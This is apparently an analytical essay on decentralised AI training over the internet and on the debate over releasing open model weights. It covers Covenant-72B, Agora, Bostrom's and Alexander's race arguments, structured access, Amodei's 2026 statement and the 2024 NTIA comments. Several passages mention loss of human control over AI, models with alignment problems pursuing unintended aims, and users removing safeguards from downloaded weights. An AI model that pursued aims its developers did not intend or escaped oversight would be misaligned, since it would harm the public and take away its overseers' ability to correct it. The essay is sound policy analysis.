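The main obstacle is the time this exchange takes. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, every participant has to send 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) per step. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, that takes 1,600 seconds, or almost 27 minutes, while a data centre may need less than a second for a step. Over 100,000 steps, participants would spend about five years waiting.

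Two easy changes reduce the waiting time. Rounding each number to 1 byte halves the data and brings the exchange down to 800 seconds. Participants can also train separately for 500 steps and then send only the total change in their weights. The exchange then averages 1.6 seconds per step, so 100,000 steps need less than two days of waiting. The real figure would be about twice as high, because the usual averaging method sends roughly double the data. The copies also drift apart while they train alone, and if they drift too far, the averaged model gets worse.

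Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) cut the data much further in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved most of the remainder to add to the next exchange. This made the data more than 146 times smaller, so participants could exchange changes every 30 steps. With a model of 72 billion parameters, they trained for 20 minutes at a time and then waited about 70 seconds.

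Every participant still needed enough memory for the whole model, which ruled out home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting a model into seven stages of consecutive layers. Each home machine holds one stage, runs its part of the calculation and passes the result to a machine with the next stage. These results are also too big to send easily over the internet, so Agora compresses them about a hundredfold. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and if one disappears, another takes over its work. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

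### The largest runs and the frontier

These are the main pretraining runs over the internet so far. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved groups of chips at once | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 3 × 10²³ |
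| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (trained with Agora) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as much text. This shows that training over a slow network need not ruin a model. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the largest training run over the internet had caught up with a model nearly three years old.

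The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B used. Newer frontier models may have used more. Marin's planned run, on donated chips, is about five times as large as Covenant's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the computation used in such training is growing about 20-fold a year, and judges that training at frontier scale this way is technically feasible. Computation for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years.

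That seems unlikely because of the number of chips it would require. Covenant-72B used up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 160 chips in total. A run a thousand times larger and equally long would need about 160,000. Covenant made pretraining modular, but each module still required a server with at least eight chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Agora's modules are small enough for a home graphics card, but it has only produced a small model, at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre.

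### Defensive accelerationism and tokens

If a data centre is more efficient, decentralised training needs another justification. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered one in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He feared both that people would lose control of AI and that a single company or government would take control of everything to prevent this. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority. His examples include better vaccines and air filters against pandemics, more secure software, and systems that let the public correct false claims.

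Supporters of d/acc share the free software movement's distrust of central control, but they also consider whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, a test that is not part of Stallman's four freedoms. D/acc therefore doesn't imply that everyone should release everything. In a second essay in January 2025, Buterin worried that powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. If legal liability for harm proved too weak, he was willing to consider temporarily cutting the world's large-scale computing power by 90 to 99%. AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. Buterin also has a direct link to the safety community through his 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute of cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute later organised the pause letter that Leahy signed.

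The case for paying people with tokens is more commercial. *GPT@home*, a post by Gensyn, which builds decentralised training systems, argues that the cost of frontier training leaves control with a handful of firms and holds back researchers elsewhere. Few volunteers will lend an expensive server for months, but more people may do so for a cryptocurrency token that could gain value. A network can pay contributors in tokens before it has any customers, much as a startup pays its staff partly in shares.

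Covenant-72B used Bittensor, a network that rewards useful AI work with its own token. A validator program tested participants' changes on small samples of text and gave higher scores to those that improved the model's predictions. It lowered the scores of participants who seemed to be copying others' work. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes and Lidin and colleagues accepted about 17, so others were usually ready to replace anyone who left.

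This solves the problem of motivation by bringing back prices, so it isn't really peer production in Benkler's sense. Benkler also cites evidence that small payments can discourage people who would have helped for free. That matters for translating sentences or writing test questions, but probably not for lending a server of B200 GPUs.

Some token networks depart further from the free software tradition than others. Covenant's developers published their weights under the Apache licence. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis want to prevent any participant from ever having all the weights, so that the model's value stays with the people who trained it. They call this a path to open-source frontier training, but users without a copy of the weights would have none of the four freedoms.

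### Ownership and oversight

Critics object that token networks may create a new set of owners rather than spread ownership widely. People with the best chips earn the most, and in Bittensor a validator's influence depends on how many tokens back it, which favours early and wealthy holders. Supporters reply that anyone can join and earn a share, which outsiders cannot do at a closed laboratory. Covenant's software limits how far one participant can move the model in each exchange, which protects the model from faulty or malicious machines but does not affect who owns the tokens.

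Companies still have important roles in these networks. Covenant's participants exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage service. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run and saved copies of the model as it trained, which seems to conflict with the aim that no single party should have all of it. Large firms can also use the same methods while controlling all the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a company could build several smaller data centres wherever there is spare electricity and train one model across them.

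The other main objection is that governments could lose track of who is training what. Epoch AI points out that many plans for regulating AI assume frontier training will stay in a few large, easily tracked sites. The usual reply is that the internet is too slow for decentralised training at that scale. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. The article's example of what the new methods had achieved was a 10-billion-parameter model, and Covenant has since trained one seven times as large. Erdil's conclusion still holds for the frontier, mainly because nobody could quietly gather 160,000 advanced chips.

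Smaller runs are harder to oversee. A government could order Pluralis to stop admitting machines, but a network without a gatekeeper might have nobody to receive the order. Buterin's emergency brake would avoid this problem by acting directly on the chips, wherever they were. But it was meant for industrial hardware, and most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards.

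## The safety community's case for limiting some releases

Like the builders of decentralised AI, OpenAI's founders worried that one company, most likely Google, would control the most powerful AI. They planned to prevent this by sharing their own work. Several of the safety community's main arguments against releasing some models first appeared in replies to that plan.

### OpenAI's promise and Sutskever's email

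In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, who chaired it with Elon Musk, went further in an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), saying that he expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence and that it would still be "open source and useable by everyone". People who adapted it would not have to share their versions, so the offer resembled a permissive software licence, without copyleft. Altman thought that if someone malicious got hold of the technology, the many AIs in other people's hands would be enough to stop the damage.

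OpenAI's founders privately planned exceptions to openness. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects some of their messages, which came out through Musk's later lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

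Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected to the public version six days after the launch. He compared a careful developer, who would test a powerful AI for years before switching it on, with a careless one who would not. The careful developer's best hope was to be well ahead. If it published everything it learned, the careless one could download the work and skip the tests, so the least careful person in the world would determine how soon a powerful AI was switched on. Alexander agreed that sharing made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in a month or so, leaving no time for a balance among many AIs to develop.

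On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. As OpenAI came closer to its goal, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

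The exchange shows that a safety argument reached the people who ran a laboratory, though Altman had thought of exceptions before Alexander wrote anything. It also shows another motive, since Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source its most advanced AI. The quotation in the main text of its post stops just before the words about recruitment.

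Sutskever kept the founders' aim of spreading the benefits but dropped the part that free software advocates care about. A person could get every benefit he described through a paid service without having any of the four freedoms of free software.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

Alexander had taken many of his fears from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom then gave the question its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published as a technical report in 2016 and in a journal in 2017. He used "openness" to mean publishing source code and scientific ideas, not weights. He expected the near-term effects to be good, because more people could use existing methods cheaply.

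He worried about the end of a race to build AI more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be close together. Suppose a developer needs six months to install and test controls after finishing the rest of its system. With a year's lead it could do this and still be first, but with a month's lead it would fall behind any rival that skipped the controls, and in a large enough field at least one probably will. Developers would face the same problem if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

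Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers build on the same published code, their AIs may all have the same fault.

He did see advantages in openness, which makes a monopoly less likely and lets outside researchers help with safety. He thought openness about safety methods was plainly good. But he judged that close competition late in the race would probably increase the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. He called his conclusions tentative, and they depend partly on whose interests count. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might favour openness because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner.

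A developer could start open and close later, as Sutskever had suggested. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can withdraw its promise of openness, the promise does not commit it to sharing anything when sharing matters most. Anyone who joined or funded OpenAI because of its 2015 announcement had that kind of promise.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could write several fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It released two mid-sized versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, it gave some research institutions early access to study the model's biases and how to detect its text, as Seger,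 Dreksler and colleagues recall in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI several chances to stop, but OpenAI could not withdraw a version it had already published. It also controlled only its own release. In August 2019, two computer science graduates from Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full-size model. GPT-2 turned out to be too weak to do much harm, so the episode is better evidence of how staging works than of whether it prevents disasters. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers and did not release the weights.

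### Four premises

Seger and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, applied these worries to weights. They thought that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm. They expected some later models to be too risky to release, at least at first, though society might become able to cope with them. Their argument, together with Alexander's and Bostrom's, depends on four premises:

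- Nobody can undo a release. A developer that finds a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Safety fixes often stop a model from doing something, so people who liked the old behaviour have a reason to keep the old version.
- Users can remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded.
- Developers cannot reliably rule out dangerous abilities in advance. People sometimes find new abilities months after a release, and fine-tuning or extra tools can add more.
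- One reckless user may be enough. If a model makes it much easier to start a pandemic, the good behaviour of millions of other users does not prevent one.

If all four claims are true, a developer should not publish the weights of a model that might have catastrophic abilities. The conclusion does not apply to a model whose worst likely misuse is better spam, because society can survive a few people misusing it that way.

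The open source side accepts much of this. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters regard this as the main strength of open weights, because no company can decide who uses them. Free software advocates agree that users can remove safeguards and consider doing so a right. OSI stresses that models acquire abilities nobody predicted, but many open source advocates conclude that more people should therefore examine the weights.

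The serious disagreement is about the reckless user. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can fix the flaw completely and send the fix to everyone automatically. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, expect advanced AI to be different, because fixes for a model are often partial and some harms need defences outside software. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary from model to model. Many on the open source side reply that the reckless user could have done the same harm without the release, an argument about marginal risk.

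### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises among developers, because it may take only one of them to release a dangerous model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general form of this problem. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for all the others. In one of the paper's examples, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

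Suppose a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and each developer with one has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If *n* developers decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one developer, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty, even if none of them is greedy or unusually careless.

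One developer's restraint therefore achieves little. If one of the thirty promised never to release such a model, the risk would fall only from 79% to 77%. People who accept this argument have good reason to want rules that cover every developer.

The assumption of independence is only partly true. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and often use the same tests. If thirty developers followed the advice of three testing organisations, there would be three independent judgements instead of thirty, and the chance of a wrong release would be 14%. But a flaw in a shared test might lead several developers to release dangerous models at once. Developers also watch one another. A company might treat its rivals' caution as a warning, or it might expect one of them to release soon and see no point in waiting. For a given error rate, shared judgement brings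 the chance of a wrong release below 79%, but competition could raise the error rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and the 5% is only an illustration.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand stronger evidence than they would if deciding alone, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and settled on guidelines. A vote among AI developers would leave out nearly everyone a release might harm, and Bostrom and colleagues consider whether those people should vote too.

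Bostrom and colleagues also raise a good objection to their own principle, which is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independence too much for other reasons. Few past mavericks could have made a mistake that killed millions, so their record is a poor guide to decisions that carry that risk.

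The calculation can also support an argument against caution, as Bostrom and colleagues recognise when they discuss vetoes. If any one of thirty authorities could block a harmless model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would.

### Structured access and other substitutes

Seger and colleagues look for ways to keep the benefits of openness without the developer releasing the model's weights.

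| Benefit of openness | Proposed substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find faults | Audits, staged release, and rewards for people who report dangerous behaviour | Developers may pick friendly auditors |
| Outsiders improve and study the model | Special access for researchers, downloads for vetted groups, and add-ons that the developer checks | Vetted groups may leak the weights |
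| More people share control | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards and regulation | The public gets a say but no copy of the model |

Structured access comes in degrees because some research needs more access than other research. Researchers measuring what a model can do may only need to ask it questions. Those studying how to make models behave better usually have to fine-tune them, which a company can allow on its own servers while it checks the training examples. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, need nearly complete access. For them, Seger and colleagues suggest research services with wider permissions, or downloads in which each copy has a unique hidden fingerprint. Downloads carry a risk of leaks. When Meta first released the LLaMA weights, it gave them only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week.

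Rewards for reporting problems have had modest results. OpenAI offered $20,000 of credits in a trial for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 reports, but the reports revealed few problems that its own testers had missed.

Critics reply that all these arrangements let developers choose who can examine their models. A company swamped with requests may favour people it knows, or those whose work helps it sell its product. Researchers may not know what to ask for, since only the company knows what the model contains. Seger and colleagues make this criticism themselves and warn of "independence by permissions", in which academics do honest work but the company decides what they can study. They want governments to consider compulsory audits, and an independent body to decide which researchers get access. They suggest Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (now the AI Security Institute) for this role.

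Such a body could prevent favouritism if the law gave it power over the companies. Without it, one clear advantage of open weights is that a researcher who embarrasses the developer can carry on working. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in July 2026 that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

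Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a statement on its website. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since users pay only for the computing power needed to run them. He agrees with the signatories of Microsoft's letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

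His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This has little to do with openness, because such a government would not need to publish any weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His secondary fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights potentially add to these secondary risks, for the reasons that Seger and colleagues gave.

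Amodei rejects a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He says that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which has never been his goal. He asks governments for these measures instead:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
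- Deter distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The tests would have to be worldwide to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

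Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories about safety. He thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop and to help attackers more than defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a society would need years to produce and distribute a defence. He wants tests before release to settle such questions, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer.

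A single testing rule would still affect open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because its safeguards work. Seger and colleagues say that assessments of open models must also consider what people could do by fine-tuning them, so an open model would have to pass even with its safeguards removed. A strict test could therefore block the release of the most capable open models even if no law mentioned openness. That would be the right result if the danger were real, but it makes Amodei's rejection of a ban less reassuring to supporters of open weights. The effect would depend largely on who ran the tests and what score counted as failure, which Amodei does not specify.

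### Safety researchers who favour openness

Amodei's position is moderate for the safety community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people, whether or not the developer releases it. Other safety researchers have argued for more openness. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that the community disagreed about openness. She thought people were right to fear that a small group would create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and choose its values.

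Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had long written about the dangers of superhuman AI, replied directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He called for open source AI and hoped to turn public opinion against large, secret projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If he was right, most of Alexander's careless strangers could not have built it from published code. This argument is much weaker when weights are published, because anyone who downloads them gets the result of the expensive computing too.

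In 2021, Connor Leahy defended EleutherAI's release of model weights as a help to outside safety researchers. Seger and colleagues agree that poor access holds back academic safety research, though in 2023 they thought interpretability methods were still too immature for researchers to make much use of the largest models. Another reason to give outsiders access, according to Bostrom, is that they may judge a system more soberly than its developers do. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities.

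These are strong reasons to give many researchers the weights of models worth studying, but weaker reasons to give everyone the weights of the most capable models, unless structured access fails as its critics expect. Other people worried about safety thought even OpenAI's early publications did harm. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that the publications would help create more close competitors to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that some of these competitors might care less about safety.

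### Whether safety arguments protect incumbents

Critics such as David Sacks suspect regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the biggest companies from competitors, and Anthropic is the obvious target. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as the only frontier laboratory still defending the closed business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on, as it prepared for a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei denied trying to shield that business.

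The history is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Alexander and Bostrom argued for limits before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI had much to sell, and Alexander was criticising a leading laboratory. Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts bill, while Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

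A sincere argument can still help the company that makes it. Two of Amodei's three requests, on chips and distillation, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and a company with a large safety staff can pass a compulsory test more easily than a small company can. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

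Openness can strengthen a big company too. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer that releases a model can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to design rules carefully than to reject them all. A test run by an independent body and applied as strictly to Anthropic's models as to Moonshot's would protect incumbents less than one the leading companies design for themselves.

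## What each side told governments, and what governments did

In February 2024 the US government asked everyone in this debate the same questions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, invited written comments until 27 March. It asked about the risks and benefits of releasing weights, how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and what lessons to draw from the history of open-source software. The answers allow a fairer comparison than essays and open letters, in which each side picks its own subject.

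NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the total at 362 and summarises 31 of them, nearly all favourable to open models. It omits all four submissions discussed below in which commenters sought some limit on release, so it can't be used to judge how opinion was divided.

### Nine answers to the same questions

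The strictest of those four was *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was nearly as strict. OpenAI (2024) defended both open and closed releases but wanted developers to test the most expensive models first. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, was more concerned with China. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Withers treated the weights of advanced models much as the government treats advanced chips.

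On the other side, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, drafted a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which 23 organisations and 24 academics signed. The signatories included Creative Commons, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), EleutherAI and Ai2, so the older movements took part directly in the debate as well as supplying its vocabulary. Several signatories also wrote separately. OSI submitted *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024). Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) wrote *Comments of New America’s Open Technology Institute* for the Open Technology Institute (OTI), which campaigns for wider access to technology. Hugging Face's submission drew on its experience of hosting models.

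Few of these submissions state who should bear the burden of proof, so that column rests partly on what each one asked for.

| Submission | Baseline for risk | Models in view | Burden of proof | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Confidence that release will not cause significant harm | Mostly future | The developer | Loss of human control; catastrophic misuse | No release without that confidence; limited access for researchers |
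| Center for AI Policy | How dangerous the model is | Future | Whoever classes models as high-risk | High-risk models spreading | Better forecasting; no wide release of high-risk weights |
| OpenAI | How dangerous the model is after safeguards | Mostly future | Developers of the costliest models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar catastrophes | Tests before release; stronger defences in society |
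| Withers, CNAS | America's position against its rivals | Present and near future | Both sides, through evidence | Rivals and criminals gaining capabilities | Spread models near China's level; discourage release of the best |
| Civil society letter | Closed models and older technology | Mostly present | Government, before it restricts | Broad restrictions that cost more than they prevent | Enforce laws against particular harms |
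| Open Source Initiative | The record of open-source software | Present | Anyone proposing limits | Users losing their autonomy | Encourage and define open-source AI |
| EleutherAI | What a restriction costs and prevents | Present | Government | Costly restrictions with little benefit | Leave open weights unrestricted |
| Hugging Face | Closed models and systems without AI | Present | Developers and platforms | Systems built to harm; rushed products | Safer design; platform rules; access on application |
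| Trivedi and Meysenburg, OTI | Closed models and what is already online | Present | Anyone alleging a harm | Power concentrated in a few companies | The same rules for open and closed models |

The first two columns account for much of the disagreement. Someone who compares an existing open model with existing closed ones will usually find that releasing it adds little danger. That comparison doesn't cover models that nobody has built yet, which were MIRI's concern. MIRI thought current systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent before more capable ones arrived.

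### What the two sides conceded

MIRI granted that access to weights lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and considered this an important reason to make current models more open. For future models, it proposed that the government fund limited access to their internals, so that researchers could continue this work without the weights spreading.

The civil society letter stated, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial", and accepted that openness may sometimes increase the risks. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) went a little further, acknowledging an "ongoing tension" between openness and safety in every part of an AI model. This is notable because OSI's definition of open-source software leaves misuse for others to address. But OSI did not say what a developer should do when the two conflict, and in the same submission it opposed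 restrictions on how people use open-source AI.

Trivedi and Meysenburg agreed that people were already using open image generators based on Stable Diffusion to produce child sexual abuse material, and that nobody had a decisive solution. This was the most specific concession from their side, and the clearest measured harm from open models that anyone on it acknowledged. NTIA pointed out, however, that people make such images with models far smaller than the ones it was considering. The executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so limiting those would not have addressed this problem.

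Both sides also distrusted the government's main way of identifying dangerous models, counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. MIRI thought this adequate for the time being but noted that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ four years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Trivedi and Meysenburg added that a malicious developer could deliberately stay just below the threshold. MIRI wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly, while the open side wanted a measure based on actual harm.

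### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

Both sides cited the same hacking case. In early 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft found that hackers working for several governments were using OpenAI's models, and cut off the hackers' access. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. Trivedi and Meysenburg cited Microsoft's account to show that hostile governments misuse closed models too. Both points are correct. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI notice the hackers and close their accounts, but it did not stop them from using the models before then.

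Another example is the poor state of safety testing. MIRI listed three questions that a developer would have to answer scientifically before calling a model safe: whether the tests bring out everything the model can do, whether the test tasks really measure the dangerous abilities, and whether they cover every way the model could cause unacceptable harm. It believed that nobody could yet answer them. CDT's *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also said that nobody really knows how well the existing tests work. MIRI concluded that developers should not release the weights of powerful models, while CDT concluded that the government should not impose broad rules based on unproven tests. Better tests would therefore do more to narrow this dispute than further argument about openness.

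Trivedi and Meysenburg also disagreed with Withers about China. They thought the Chinese government would be wary of American models, for fear of hidden flaws in the code, and would want its own. Withers argued that some Chinese laboratories had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality. He also argued that published weights undermined the export controls on chips, because a Chinese company could download a model that it lacked the chips to train. He advised publishing models at or slightly above China's level, which might make Chinese developers dependent on them, and holding back better ones. That strategy assumed that the United States would stay ahead in open models, but by 2026 American companies were downloading Chinese ones.

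NTIA also asked how long open models took to match closed ones. MIRI estimated about two years by comparing GPT-3.5 with Mixtral 8x7B. NTIA quotes the Center for AI Policy's estimate of a year and a half, and Stability AI's claim that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to eight or ten. Withers thought the gap might widen because training was becoming more expensive and the leading laboratories more secretive. He also argued that companies that spend a billion dollars on a model may not want to give it away. He was partly right about the companies, since Meta's April 2026 model was closed, but Chinese developers kept releasing weights and kept the gap short.

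### Published code as protected speech

The signatories of the civil society letter warned that limits on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. The argument comes from three court cases over US export rules in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, cited the same dispute to argue that restrictions on dual-use technology hurt the American economy without stopping the people they are aimed at.

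Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the rules required him to get a licence first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which later signed the 2024 letter, backed his challenge to the rules. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. It compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas precisely. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens, which American courts hardly ever allow.

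The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its export rules soon afterwards, and the rehearing never took place. CDT quotes the opinion's passage about mathematicians at length, but a withdrawn opinion does not bind any court.

*Junger v. Daley*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, is a sounder precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it applied a less demanding test than the *Bernstein* panel had, since code also makes a computer do things. Under that test, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly reduce it. CDT counts the decision as a defeat for the government, but it was a limited one, because the judges sent the case back to a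 lower court to consider the new export rules and did not decide whether those were constitutional.

In the third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had published a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech even if normally only machines read it. But it upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

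It is unclear whether this protection extends to weights. CDT admits that they differ from source code in a way that may matter, because the earlier courts stressed that some people can read code, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. CDT replies that weights are arguably more expressive than an encryption program, because they mathematically summarize an enormous amount of human writing. It adds that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, which users do when they run a model.

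The second reply works better for a chatbot that explains history than for an agent that breaks into computers. *Corley* suggests that a court could accept that weights are speech and still let the government restrict them for what they do. The form of the restriction would then matter a great deal. CDT considers a licence before publication the most vulnerable kind of rule, and says it would need clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. Penalties after publication are legally safer but much less useful against a danger that begins at release. Safety advocates therefore most want a licence requirement, which courts would examine most harshly.

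### What NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended no limits on the release of model weights for the time being. It said there was not enough evidence to show either that such limits were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government meanwhile collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access to weights.

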